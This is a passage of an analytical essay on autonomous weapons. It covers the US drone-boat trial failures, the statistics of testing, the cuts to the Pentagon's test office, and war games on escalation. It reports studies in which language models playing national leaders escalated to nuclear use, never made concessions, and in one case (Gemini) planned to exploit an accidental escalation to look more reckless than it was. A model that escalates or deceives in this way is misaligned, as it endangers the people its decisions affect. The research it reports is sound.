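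Lack of evidence may be the most practical obstacle to holding anyone responsible. Mako points out that drones without a data link may leave no operator's log or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because some drones failed to explode and had readable memory, but Russia can easily encrypt the memory of future drones. At Bakhmut there seems to be no record of the attack. Even if Schmitt is right about who is responsible, a prosecutor might be unable to prove it.

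Armies could reduce this problem by recording, before each launch, the area, the time limit, the permitted targets and what reconnaissance had shown. The record would survive the drone's destruction and show what the commander knew. But the force that launched the drone would control the record, and the unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike suggests that a government can withhold such records for a long time.

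## Testing autonomous systems: the US drone-boat trials of 2025

A commander who launches a machine that nobody can call back depends on what its testers learned beforehand. In 2025, three US Navy trials of self-driving speedboats went wrong within three months.

The Pentagon's $1 billion Replicator programme, launched in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. Commanders wanted to use swarms of them to hinder a Chinese advance on Taiwan. Ukraine had already driven back Russia's Black Sea Fleet with sea drones, but those are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each. The US wanted a fleet that could move in swarms without human command, at a cost of up to a few million dollars a boat.

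### Three failures in three months

In May, Navy personnel tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril. More than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled. According to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day towing them to shore. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was immediately corrected and checked. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril answered this and other reports with a blog post that said "We do fail … a lot", as The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* notes.

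The second failure lasted three minutes and nearly killed a towboat captain. On 23 June, support boats were towing drone boats built by BlackSea Technologies out of a Californian harbour, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), reports that one drone boat then went into autonomous mode, in which it had to keep 80 metres away from every other object. The drone, which was running software from the defence contractor L3Harris, sped off while still tied to its towboat, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. Then it turned and came back at speed. Another captain steered between the drone and the swimmer, and a third boat's crew pulled the swimmer out.

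Safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released the lock on autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. Manson calls this a "fat-finger mistake", but the lock was also poorly designed, because a single mistaken message could release it from a distance. Engineers addressed this weakness by adding a physical button to block accidental commands, and they made the boats display their mode prominently. The 80-metre rule probably explains why the drone pulled away, since a boat on a short rope cannot comply with it, but nobody has explained why the drone came back.

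In July, a drone boat stalled during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best models. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its starboard side, flew over the deck and landed in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that BlackSea built one boat and its rival Saronic built the other. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. An unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed the June and July accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software supplied by other companies. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. The unit gave no reason, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety.

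Each boat's response would have been safe for a boat alone on open water. But a dozen boats idling in the dark were a hazard to vessels that had to steer around them, and a boat could not safely keep 80 metres clear of a vessel it was roped to. Stopping also did not protect the boat that stalled in July.

### What a test is for

Engineers test parts of a system against a specification while they are still building it. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary users try the whole system under realistic conditions. According to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, this testing is meant to assess whether a weapon "will actually be useful in combat". Good results in the earlier tests do not guarantee good results in operational testing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with how it performs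 in operations.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the US rules for operational tests of AI. Testers must measure how often a system performs tasks nobody intended, whether users can predict what it will do, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. The June boat would have done badly on all of these. It sped off while still under tow, its mode was not prominently displayed, and the towboat's captain had no way to take control of it.

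Most of the known faults arose from interactions: between a remote operator and a lock, between one company's boat and another's software, and between a distance rule and a tow rope. The trials were useful because testing each part separately could easily have missed these faults. But they did not address the hardest questions. According to Manson, Replicator's managers were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat, let alone sending one to coordinate an attack with others. The accidents also provide no evidence of whether such a boat could distinguish a warship from a ferry.

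### Why clean trials prove so little

A fault that stops a dozen boats at once is easy to find, but showing that a rare fault is rare enough to accept is much harder.

Suppose a boat has a probability p of failing on each voyage, and the voyages are independent. The chance of n voyages without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers who have seen n clean voyages want to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies

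(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule gives 3/21, or about 14%, for the X-62A's 21 flights, slightly above the exact figure of 13%. To show that a boat fails on fewer than one voyage in 10,000, testers need 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 voyages without a failure, and more if one fails.

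| Failures during the trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Years at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 14.4 |

A boat that only just meets the standard will almost certainly not pass. Even one that fails once in 20,000 voyages, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure.

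A failure rate of one in 10,000 voyages may still be too high. A fleet of 1,000 boats that each sailed once a day would have a failure every ten days on average, which is tolerable for a stalled engine but not for an attack on a ferry. In the example based on Patriot's 2003 traffic, the software could mistake at most about one friendly flight in 400,000 for a missile if 99% of its alarms had to be real. Proving that would take 1.2 million flights without such a mistake, 29 times as many as coalition aircraft flew in that war.

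Given this, companies' own figures look less reassuring. In late 2025, after two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests, the company told Reuters that the failures under discussion were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests (*U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*). If there were two failures in 400 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6.3/400, or 1.6%, which is one test in 63. Reuters could not establish how many Altius flights had failed.

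Testers can learn more from each trial by recording how close the boats came to one another, not just whether they collided. A trend in near misses can reveal a danger long before the first crash. But this works only for failures that develop gradually. The June failure was sudden, as the boat was sitting in neutral until one message arrived.

### Why war differs from the test range

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of later use and independent of each other. The May failures violate the second assumption. If a dozen boats idle together because of the same software, that should not count as a dozen independent failures. Similarly, thirty boats that behave well on one calm afternoon provide much less evidence than thirty independent voyages.

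A failure rate also belongs to a machine in a particular mix of conditions. Imagine a boat that never fails in calm water and fails once in 100 voyages in rough water. If 1% of the trials take place in rough water, testers will measure the overall rate as

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If half the voyages in a war are in rough water, the rate becomes 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 200, even though the boat has not changed. Anduril had a similar problem with its Ghost reconnaissance drone. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and Russian jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans in Ukraine. A later model did well in several climates, but American soldiers found that its power management needed work in extreme cold.

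Unlike rough weather, an enemy looks for the conditions in which a system fails and then creates them. If a pattern of signals that confuses the software occurs naturally once in a million voyages, random trials will almost never include it. Once an enemy discovers the pattern, the boat may meet it on every voyage. Probability is of little use here because the enemy decides how often the failure occurs.

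Software updates cause a different problem because trials of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. A team that runs 300 trials a month and changes the software every month never has more than 300 trials of the current version, so those trials alone can never show a failure rate below 3/300, or 1%. Yet frequent updates are a selling point. Anduril's spokesperson told Reuters that its teams "push software updates in real time" in combat.

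Machines that pass every test alone may also fail when they operate together. If each of thirty boats can be moving, stalled or under tow, the fleet can be in 3³⁰ combinations of states, about 206 trillion. Combinatorial testing, which the US manual recommends, makes this manageable by concentrating on small groups of boats. A few dozen well-chosen trials can cover every combination of states for each of the 435 pairs, including a stalled boat in the path of a moving one, but they may still miss a fault that takes three boats to produce.

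### What each method can establish

No single method gets around all these problems, so testers combine several.

A computer can simulate a million voyages in less time than a crew needs for a few hundred real ones, and can include storms, collisions and broken sensors at no risk. The US manual calls for simulation in these "infrequent and dangerous conditions". But a million runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is low in the simulated harbour. If the programmers left out tow ropes, the simulation could not reproduce the June accident. The manual therefore requires testers to check how accurately a simulation represents the system and its surroundings, which still takes some live trials.

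In adversarial testing, testers deliberately try to make the system fail. They feed it random or invalid inputs, or act as an enemy who tampers with its data or tries to deceive it. The manual requires such attacks in survivability tests. A tester who had worked through every message a dock operator could send to a boat under tow might have found the June fault in an afternoon. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but when testers find none, there may still be weaknesses they lacked the time or skill to find, so the result can't be turned into a failure rate.

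Formal verification escapes the arithmetic of trials altogether. It is a mathematical proof that a component meets a written specification for every possible input, and it suits small pieces of software such as the lock on the June boat. Engineers could have proved this:

- while the lock is on, autonomous mode is off.

The proof would have been correct and the towboat would still have capsized, because the operator's message released the lock. The property that mattered was a different one:

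- while the boat is under tow, no remote message can release the lock.

Somebody has to think of that sentence before anyone can prove it, and the boat needs some way to register that it is under tow. The button that engineers added afterwards does a similar job in hardware. Nobody can write a comparable sentence for "recognises a ferry", so proofs can cover the software around a classifier, as in run-time assurance, but cannot establish whether the classifier is right.

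Staged fielding limits the damage from whatever the earlier methods missed. A navy might start with a few unarmed boats in empty water, then add traffic, more boats and finally weapons. Three hundred voyages without a failure in the first stage would show a failure rate below 1% in empty water. That could justify moving to busier water, but it would be a poor reason to load explosives. The method works only if someone sets the standard for each stage in advance and keeps to it when a deadline approaches.

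Monitoring in use is the only method that measures performance in real conditions. The US manual calls for automatic alerts, ways to disengage a misbehaving system or return it to an earlier version, and prompt detection of "data drift", when the inputs no longer resemble those the system learned from. But the information arrives after the failure, and only if someone collects it. A jammed drone that blows itself up sends back no data. News of peacetime accidents can also be slow to reach outsiders. The AI Incident Database's public entry on the capsizing, *Incident 1561* (2026), dates from a year after the event. A Senate bill would set up an official US repository of failures and near misses.

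Retesting after updates can show that old faults have not come back. It is less likely to catch new ones, because the stored tests are based on past failures. Developers may also tune a system to the tests. Under the manual, testers keep an independent set of data that the developers never see, which is meant to prevent this. This set includes examples unlike anything in the training data and is supposed to grow over time.

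### Where the official rules stop

The US manual is sensible but leaves out a great deal. It sets no number of trials and doesn't require formal proofs. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them "mature". The best AlphaDogfight practice opponent learned to fight through reinforcement learning, and the language model the Pentagon used in Maven is a form of generative AI. The exclusion is reasonable, since nobody has a settled way to test these systems, but it means the manual gives the least guidance on the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

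Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers AI from planning through verification to later modification, and gives each major defence organisation a senior officer responsible for how it uses AI. Its cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Under the directive, teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

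The ministry refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does, and that almost any concept could probably be delivered safely if teams follow the process. This approach is reasonable for a logistics program but rather optimistic for a weapon, because some tasks may be impossible to verify, and a process built on the expectation of eventual success gives a team little encouragement to stop.

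### Fewer testers

On 27 May 2025, the same month the Anduril-run boats idled, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress had created the office in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and an anti-aircraft gun, to oversee the armed services' tests independently. DOT&E reported the poor results of the Army's IVAS goggles. Hegseth's order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

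Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that they would save $300 million a year and that an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). His memo also called these functions "nonessential" and "nonstatutory", meaning no law required them (The Washington Times, 2025).

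The complaint that DOT&E is redundant has some merit, since the services run their own tests and DOT&E mostly checks their plans and results. But people who want to buy a weapon have reasons to be lenient with it, and the office exists to provide a second opinion. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian posts before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives a starting figure of 126, also citing GAO. Although the number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173, the number per post rose, by GAO's count, from three before the order to nearly six in June 2025.

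GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults had increased. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the order had stopped the work of the outside institute that managed the data. Staff also fear that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on that route.

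The cuts cannot have caused the drone-boat accidents, which began before the cuts could have had much effect. They are more likely to do harm later, through faults that nobody looked for. Outsiders will also find that harm harder to notice, because all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. In their letter, the lawmakers complain that the Pentagon had still offered no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

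The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries", which would be difficult with so much less money.

### Is early fielding the best test?

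Defence start-ups respond to most of these difficulties by putting machines into soldiers' hands early and fixing what breaks. "Test failures are a natural – and intentional – part of that process," Anduril's spokesperson told Reuters. The Pentagon described its own drone trials as "competitive and iterative".

The argument for early fielding is strong. No test range reproduces the Russian army's jammers, and Anduril says the updated Ghost it sent to Ukraine in December 2023 had addressed the problems encountered there earlier that year. A fielded fleet of 500 boats making one voyage a day would also complete 30,000 voyages in two months, which would take the test team in the table four years. And more people die when an army has to wait for a weapon it needs, a much stronger consideration for Ukraine than for a country at peace.

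*The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*, from the opinion newsletter Defense Tech Signals, accepts that test failures are normal and that a company may treat soldiers as test users if everyone understands this. It objects to a company advertising a product as ready for battle and then, when it fails, explaining that it is still in development. Anduril had described Altius as battle-ready before the two crashes. On the day of the first crash, the Pentagon announced a further Altius purchase worth up to $50 million, so the test can hardly have informed the decision.

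Early fielding also produces evidence only if someone records failures and the software stays the same long enough to count them. Ukraine keeps the performance of its weapons secret, and at Bakhmut the drones sent back no video. Those 30,000 voyages would provide little evidence if the boats received new software every week.

Whether it is acceptable to learn from an autonomous system's failures depends largely on who they harm. When a reconnaissance drone crashes, its owner loses a drone and learns something. If an armed boat mistakes a ferry for a landing craft, the people harmed never agreed to take part in the test, and it may take several such mistakes to establish the error rate. Navies could collect much of the same evidence without that risk by sending the boats out unarmed, letting the software pick targets, and having people compare its choices with their own.

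## War games on escalation by machines

If an armed drone boat fires on the wrong ship, that ship's navy may fire back before anyone can explain the mistake. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent although no side intended it. No two major powers have fought each other with large autonomous forces, so most of the evidence comes from war games, in which people or language models play the leaders and commanders in an invented crisis.

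### How machines could escalate a crisis

A machine's error can start an escalation, because the other side sees the attack but not the fault that caused it. Short decision times make errors harder to catch. Patriot crews sometimes had only seconds to decide, and *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that supervision under such pressure turns into rubber-stamping.

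Machines can also confuse the signals that governments send. A government may pull a warship back from a disputed line to show that it wants to reduce tension, but an opponent's software may not treat this as a concession. Conversely, an opponent may read a message into a manoeuvre that no person ordered. Both sides may also take more chances with uncrewed systems.

The most dramatic possibility is that two sides' automatic responses set each other off. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the fear of "flash wars", a term that recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs drove down American share prices within minutes. Suppose that each exchange of fire takes 5 seconds and that people need 10 minutes to review what is happening:

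10 minutes / 5 seconds = 600 / 5 = 120 exchanges

This assumes that both sides let their weapons return fire automatically, that every response triggers another, that nobody pauses the weapons during the review and that neither side runs out of ammunition. Two ships with 40 missiles each would run out long before the 120th exchange.

The result also depends on how strongly each side responds. If every exchange is 10% more violent than the one before, the violence is about 90,000 times greater after 120 such increases (1.1¹²⁰). If every exchange is 10% less violent, the fighting dies out, and the total violence is only about ten times that of the first exchange. The rules for responding therefore determine whether the violence grows. If it does, greater speed lets it grow further before people can intervene.

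### RAND's game with human players

The American research organisation RAND ran a war game in which people commanded forces with many autonomous systems. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the moves.

American and Japanese ships held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully automatic, but China only watched. China's AI then ordered one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players were bewildered and saw no point in the move. After the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.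 China then fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with casualties. The game ended at that point, but the American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

Lead researcher Yuna Wong said of the first deaths in the war game described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), "It was a different game after that." Wong also said that the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

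RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the war game. The published moves are better evidence that the escalation came from misread signals and the apparent low risk of attacking uncrewed systems. The players took time to puzzle over the blockade, and people decided to sink the submarine. China's attacks on drones and an empty cargo ship may have seemed low-risk, but they provoked a response that killed a crew.

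The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. They considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. The United States and Japan had roughly this arrangement, but it also left them reacting to China's moves. The researchers considered escalation most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's position. This was one game with one set of players, so it shows how a crisis could escalate but not how often that would happen.

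### Language models as players

Researchers can run far more war games with language models than with people. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models acting for invented nations. All five escalated to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races tended to develop, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Some models justified their choices by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

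That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) put national security experts (107 in an early version) and players simulated by language models through the same US-China crisis. Players chose how to use a new AI weapon near Taiwan, then recommended what to do after it misfired and killed or injured Chinese personnel. They had no nuclear option. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices.

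*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose what they would actually do. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

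Each model took a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%), which may be slightly too high. The figure includes every action from a tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher options are only threats. In three cases, a side threatened a strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so probably between 17 and 20 games had an actual strike.

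None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. Under Payne's rules, a nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into something one to three steps more severe, and the opponent was not told that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other. If the chance of an accident is 10%, the chance of at least one in 20 such actions is

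1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Payne chose how often they occurred, so the figure doesn't indicate how common accidents are in real forces. The danger is still real, because a leader who stops one step short of catastrophe and stays there is relying on no accident happening.

### What the deadlines did

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for 40 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

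This evidence that time pressure makes a model more dangerous is weaker than it looks, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that their government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

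The fairest of these scenarios is a contest over mineral deposits, and its description does not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still reached the tactical level in both of its games, which suggests that the deadline mattered. But two games is a small sample, and the winner took everything, which also encourages risk-taking. A better test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

A deadline in a game also rules out retaliation, because nobody can respond to a strike made on the last turn. Real deadlines rarely have this effect. A government that used nuclear weapons an hour before an ultimatum expired could still face retaliation the next day.

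### Newer tests and smaller numbers

Later in 2026, CSIS and the company Scale AI published a much larger test with very different results, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026). It asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

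The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%

The rest of the gap presumably comes from the scenarios, the rules, the models and how each side's moves provoked the other. A low rate per answer is not very reassuring if a crisis involves many answers.

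The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option (a threat or a strike) in some runs but not in others. Models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

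The language a model reasons in can change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), models were told to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the runs in English and none in Japanese. The rate rose to 93% when an English prompt explicitly told it to reason in English, but was 37% when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese instead. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

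League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, found in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that changing the goal could have a similar effect. In their games, models playing two nuclear powers with a border dispute set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models began using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goal, the free choice of moves or something about the models best explains why their results differ from Payne's.

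### From a game to a real crisis

The scoring is the biggest problem with drawing conclusions from Payne's games. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Payne concludes that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage, but the rules guaranteed much of that advantage. If the games had instead taken territory from whichever side used nuclear weapons first, the leaders might have been much calmer.

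The models' training is another possible explanation. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Both say much less about how to accept defeat. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models but not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

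A model has nothing at stake in such a game, and it may choose differently when it has reason to think a decision is real. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Games with human players have a similar weakness. Proud Prophet, an American war game of 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, though no such war has happened. Even so, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

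The largest difference between these games and likely real use is that the models' choices took effect at once. A real model would more likely summarise intelligence or draft options for a person, who could reject them. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people often reject advice, but those experiments concerned aircraft and single strikes. A more relevant test would put experienced officials through a simulated crisis with models that sometimes recommend escalation, and count how often the officials follow that advice.

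Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that war games using language models should not inform military plans or policy without a documented case that they are safe to rely on. In many of these games, one model decides what a player tries to do and another decides the result, so a mistake about the world can become a fact in the game. Matlin would use the games only to expose failures in models that might influence decisions. They suit this purpose because even an unrealistic game can reveal inconsistency that an adviser should not show, such as recommending restraint in English but a strike after a small change of wording.

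### Could machines calm a crisis?

Advocates of AI in military command argue that leaders may have only minutes to make a very hard decision, and that software could pick out the important signals and set out the options faster than their staff. In response, Lawfare cites Cold War near misses in which automated systems failed and people chose not to escalate. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. These cases support keeping people in charge, but they don't count against better warning systems. Software that compared the satellite's report with data from other sensors might have helped Petrov.

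Machines might also be more patient than people, because they do not get tired or angry and cannot be voted out for looking weak. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one of Payne's scenarios without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other simulations in which nuclear strikes occurred but were usually limited, and most crises ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. But patience is a disadvantage when only one side has it, and Payne found that opponents learned to exploit GPT-5.2's restraint.

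The best evidence that drones can calm a crisis comes from a real one in 2019, when President Trump decided not to retaliate after Iran shot down a US drone. But drones may also make incidents more common. Nobody has good estimates of either effect. If drones made incidents five times as common and each one a quarter as likely to lead to retaliation, the expected number of retaliations would rise by a quarter (5 × 0.25 = 1.25).

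### Nuclear weapons and the time to decide

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having made some form of this commitment.

The American and Chinese leaders' statement was worth making, because a machine that launched nuclear weapons by mistake could do more harm than any other system in this field. But the statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification, and the nuclear clause in the US defence bill could bind only the United States. The statement also leaves open what a model may do before the decision. A president with four minutes and one recommendation is formally in control, much like a Patriot operator who trusts the symbol on the screen. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer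 to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025), Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that the Pentagon appeared to have no standing guidance on AI in nuclear command. Hirsh also reports experts' concern that nuclear decisions are getting harder to keep separate from conventional ones, where AI is already in use.

Hypersonic missiles could make the time shorter still. They fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. Long-range ballistic missiles are just as fast, but they climb into space, where a radar on the ground can see them from far away. A hypersonic glider flies lower and stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth for longer. The distance d at which a ground radar can first see an object at height h is roughly

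d = √(2 × R × h)

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 km. Suppose both missiles cover the ground at 4 km per second:

| Missile | Height | Distance when first visible | Time to impact at the radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 500 km | About 2,500 km | About 10 minutes |
| Hypersonic glider | 40 km | About 700 km | About 3 minutes |

Satellites can detect the heat of a launch earlier, so a government with good satellites might still get the first warning. But it would have less time to work out where the missile was going, which matters if the possible targets include its capital or its nuclear forces.

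Shorter warning times are a reason to automate missile interception but a poor reason to automate retaliation, because a country whose submarines can strike back after an attack does not have to decide within three minutes. Making those submarines and their communications harder to destroy gives leaders more time than faster advice would.

### Hotlines and operating rules

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their navies. Proposals for autonomous systems borrow from both.

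A hotline would let a government explain that a machine had fired by mistake, which the other side might otherwise have no way of knowing, but it would not make the explanation believable. In Payne's games, models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. Gemini observed that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and planned to take advantage of this. A government might therefore need to offer evidence, such as the weapon's records, or ground the other weapons that run the same software. If each exchange between machines took five seconds, 24 would take place before a call that took two minutes to connect.

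Operating rules, such as minimum distances between uncrewed vessels or limits on when a machine may return fire, can take effect before officials call each other. Breaking Defense describes a war game by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution on such rules for encounters with China. The experts who took part concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China rejected them or agreed to them and then broke them.

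One side could break a chain of automatic responses on its own, because the chain needs two participants. If American drones had to wait for a person's approval after three automatic shots, the chain would break after about 15 seconds, however the Chinese drones were programmed. The drawback is that the American drones would be easy targets if China really were attacking. That risk is reasonable for uncrewed patrols in peacetime, but not for a warship under missile attack. The rule could exempt the interception of incoming missiles, because it gives an opponent little reason to retaliate.

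## US rules: Directive 3000.09 and the dispute with Anthropic

Either the Pentagon, which writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, or Congress could require American drones to wait for a person's approval after three automatic shots. A software company could also try to impose this rule as a condition of sale. In 2026 the Pentagon was supposed to rewrite its policy, and both houses of Congress were working on legislation. The Pentagon blacklisted the AI company Anthropic in a dispute over two military uses of its models that Anthropic refused to allow, and Anthropic went to court.

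### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 adds a review by senior officials to the ordinary process of buying a weapon. The review is for autonomous weapons, and a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode counts as one. The Department of Defense exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
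- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some kinds of jamming do.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode belongs to the second group when it defends a base against missiles. An aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew inside, so the exemption covers the kind of weapon that killed the Tornado's crew. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review, and automatic fire is easiest to justify against a mass missile attack. But the exemption depends on a weapon's intended use, and in 2003 the Patriots were operating among many friendly aircraft.

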